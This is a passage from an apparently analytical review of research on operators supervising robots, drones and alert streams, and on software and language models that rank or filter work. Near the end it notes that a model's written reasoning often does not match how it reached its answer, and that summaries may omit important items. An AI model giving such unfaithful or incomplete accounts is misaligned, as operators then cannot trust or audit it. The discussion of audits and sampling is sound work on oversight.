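In the first study, 16 people supervised two, four, six or eight simulated robots on eight-minute missions. The robots had to fetch 22 objects from an unfamiliar building. The operator chose their destinations and corrected their routes. To help a robot pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for searching video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

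Scores were highest with four to six robots and lower with eight. Operators could have left some of the eight robots unused, but only three people did. Many of the others sent too many robots into the building and couldn't get them all out in time.

Crandall and colleagues then built a simulation from four measured parts:

- how a robot's state changes while the operator is helping it
- how it changes while the operator is busy elsewhere
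- how long the operator takes to choose the next robot
- which robot the operator chooses

They kept the first three parts and searched for better choices, expressed as a priority list for each minute of the mission. The best lists gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes. With eight robots, the simulation predicted that an operator who followed these lists would score nearly three points more, collect more than one extra object and lose fewer than half as many robots.

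Twelve new participants tried the eight-robot mission in three modes. In manual mode they chose the robots themselves. In guided mode the software highlighted recommended robots in orange, but they could still choose any robot. In automatic mode they clicked "Next" and the software chose the robot, although they could turn off a recommendation they disliked.

Average scores were higher in the manual and guided modes than in automatic mode, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.609). The statistical test also appears to have treated the 36 missions as the work of 36 different people, which made it less likely to detect a real difference. The experiment's stronger result is therefore that the predicted improvement did not appear. It doesn't establish that dictating is worse than guiding, or that guidance is better than no advice.

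Small changes made the predictions wrong. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, so the map search took 15 seconds instead of 20. Even after the researchers corrected for this, the simulation predicted too many collected objects and less than half the actual number of lost robots.

People in automatic mode took 1.6 seconds longer to deal with each robot than people in the first study, apparently because they hadn't chosen the robot and sometimes had to work out what it was doing. This delay caused much of the remaining error in the simulation's predictions. When the researchers put the measured times into the simulation, its predictions fitted the results.

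A company could measure the effect of a new mouse before relying on its model. The 1.6 seconds would be harder to predict, because the model was built on how people behaved when they had the choice, and taking it away changed their behaviour.

Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least, although participants rated their workload lowest in automatic mode. Their choices matched the software's priorities about 60% of the time in guided mode and 50% in manual mode, where they couldn't see those priorities. Most thought the recommendations were neither ideal nor important, but several said the highlighting had alerted them to a robot they might otherwise have missed.

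Crandall and colleagues conclude that models should guide operators' attention rather than control it. This is a sensible precaution, since operators can ignore a bad recommendation. But the case for it depends more on the fragility of the models' predictions and on participants' preferences than on participants' scores.

### Adjusting work to the operator's state

Software could also hold back minor work, or send it to a colleague, when an operator is overloaded. To do this, it has to estimate the operator's workload. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory methods that do so with over 90% accuracy, but these require body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which many crews would not accept. Existing tools also can't reliably tell too much work from too little, as the research on air traffic controllers found.

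Commands are easier to record. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson used data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones and rerouted them when airspace closed. Software used measures such as how many new routes a pilot sent, and how soon, to predict whether the pilot would rate their workload high or low. It was right 64% to 76% of the time, depending on the kind of workload, compared with about half for guessing. The researchers tried every combination of measures and reported the best, so those figures are probably optimistic.

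Chandarana and colleagues hope that software will eventually suggest handing some drones to another operator when workload gets too high. They haven't tested this, and at 75% accuracy a quarter of the workload judgements would be wrong. Some operators would lose drones they could manage, and some overloaded operators would get no relief. After each handover, the new operator would also have to catch up on what the drones were doing.

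In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used software to try to predict whether an operator would respond correctly to alarms. Ninety-two people, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and the analysis covered 87 of the participants. The software used records that a plant could collect without extra sensors, such as how many alarms occurred and how many displays the operator opened. The best version was right in 89.5% of cases and predicted 77.8% of the failures.

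However, much of that accuracy came from knowing which fault the operator faced. People nearly always coped with the easiest fault and usually failed with the hardest, which involved an alarm flood. By the study's estimates, predicting failure for the hardest fault and success for the other two would have been right about 82% of the time. Several measures also covered the whole session, so the software would have less data halfway through, when there was still time to help.

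Amazu and colleagues didn't use the predictions to reroute work, but they gave one group an AI aid that detected the fault early and offered shortened instructions. People using it responded faster to the two easier faults, but the aid did not significantly improve their success rate in the alarm flood, when they most needed help.

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating an operator's workload from the situation instead of from the operator. Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat system and watches a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand connected devices. The software would treat workload as high if, for example, the submarine was at periscope depth, was tracking more than 15 other vessels or had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It would then hold back minor cybersecurity alerts.

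An intrusion may do the most harm when the crew is busiest, so Conklin and colleagues keep a separate estimate of exposure to attack. This estimate rises when the submarine is communicating with the outside world, which makes the software pass on more alerts. The approach is plausible, but they have not tested any of it, and they describe the link between surroundings and people's ability to review alerts as a hypothesis.

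None of these three systems has been tested with operators on duty. Chandarana's pilots were professionally qualified but worked in a simulation, Amazu's participants were mostly students, and the submarine system has had no participants.

### Language models that rank and summarise

Language models can read material that a conventional scheduler can't use, such as messages, logs and explanations that other AI systems write. A natural place to use them is a security operations centre, where analysts look for intrusions into computer networks. In 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited by Conklin and colleagues, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false. At those rates, a team that skipped alerts at random would leave about 510 of roughly 760 real ones unread every day.

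The best evidence from working staff is a 2025 study by Singh and others, which Conklin and colleagues summarise. It followed analysts in a live security centre, who used language models mainly to make sense of alerts and gather context, not to make final decisions. Singh and others advise that models show analysts evidence instead of recommendations.

This is useful evidence of what analysts chose to delegate, but it doesn't measure how often the models ranked an alert wrongly or left out something important. Models have also improved a lot since then, and analysts may now be willing to delegate more. SpaceHMchat's perfect score on 50 spacecraft tasks does measure performance, but recognising the condition of one power system is a much narrower task than deciding which of many streams a controller should read.

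A control room would need at least two error rates for a model that writes summaries: how often it states something the streams don't support, and how often it omits something that matters. If the summary links each statement to its source, an operator can catch unsupported statements by checking the links, but there is no link to check for something the summary omits.

Asking the model to explain its choices is only a partial safeguard. Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that the reasoning a model writes out often doesn't match the process that produced its answer. Reading the explanation also takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

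### What a filter hides

The case for letting software decide is that operators can't look at everything. Suppose 500 messages arrive in a shift, ten of them matter, and the operator has time to read 50. Picking 50 at random would catch one of the ten on average. If software puts 95% of the important messages in its top 50, the operator will see nine or ten, missing about one every two shifts. An experienced operator would do much better than random, but would have to be extraordinarily good to match the software without reading most of the messages.

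Software already makes some of this choice at Waymo, where it assigns requests to the company's agents. This is reasonable when requests are short and similar and waiting is safe.

The case against letting software decide is that the operator can't know what it left out. Operators can question a bad recommendation because it appears on the screen, but they can't tell a message ranked 300th from one that never arrived. An average score can also hide the problem. In the four-drone experiment that Cummings and Mitchell used to measure waiting, the operators whose drones fired unless the operator vetoed it had the best results on several measures. But *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that those operators' drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake.

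People are not a dependable backup either. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise one simulated robot as it explored four sets of tunnels, stepping in once in each. Most said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. In one set, though, the robot's main mistake was to go back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one. A robot can't ask for help with a mistake it doesn't recognise, and only a few participants noticed this one. In that set, the robot did better overall when nobody intervened. Participants' confidence was no guide to their skill, as novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators rated theirs at 6.8.

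On this evidence, software can reasonably set the order of work when the requests are alike and someone has measured the consequences of delay. When an unfamiliar fault could be serious, it is safer for software to rank the streams but keep them all available to the operator. Ranking still doesn't give the operator time to read the whole list, so a control room also needs a way to check what the software ranks low.

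Conklin and colleagues would require their system to save every alert it handles without a person, so that someone can audit those decisions later. The system would also have to send people a sample of alerts for compulsory review. Conklin and colleagues hope regular reviews would also stop operators from approving everything automatically.

Random checks are better for estimating how often a filter hides important alerts than for catching each one. If software hides 1,000 alerts a day, five of which matter, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five. After 50 days, the reviewer will have read 1,000 hidden alerts and found about five important ones, enough for a rough estimate. If the reviewer finds none in that time, the share of hidden alerts that matter is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean up to three a day.

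A control room can get an answer sooner by planting harmless test anomalies and counting how many the software hides. The result applies only to the kinds of anomaly someone thought to plant, so the control room still needs the random sample.

Operators can also look directly at streams the software has not flagged. With 40 such streams and one look a minute, choosing at random would leave a lasting fault unseen for about 40 minutes on average and sometimes for much longer. Going through the streams in order would halve the average to 20 minutes and guarantee a look within 40. If each look takes ten seconds, these checks would use a sixth of the operator's time. They would probably catch a slow leak but miss most faults that last only five minutes.
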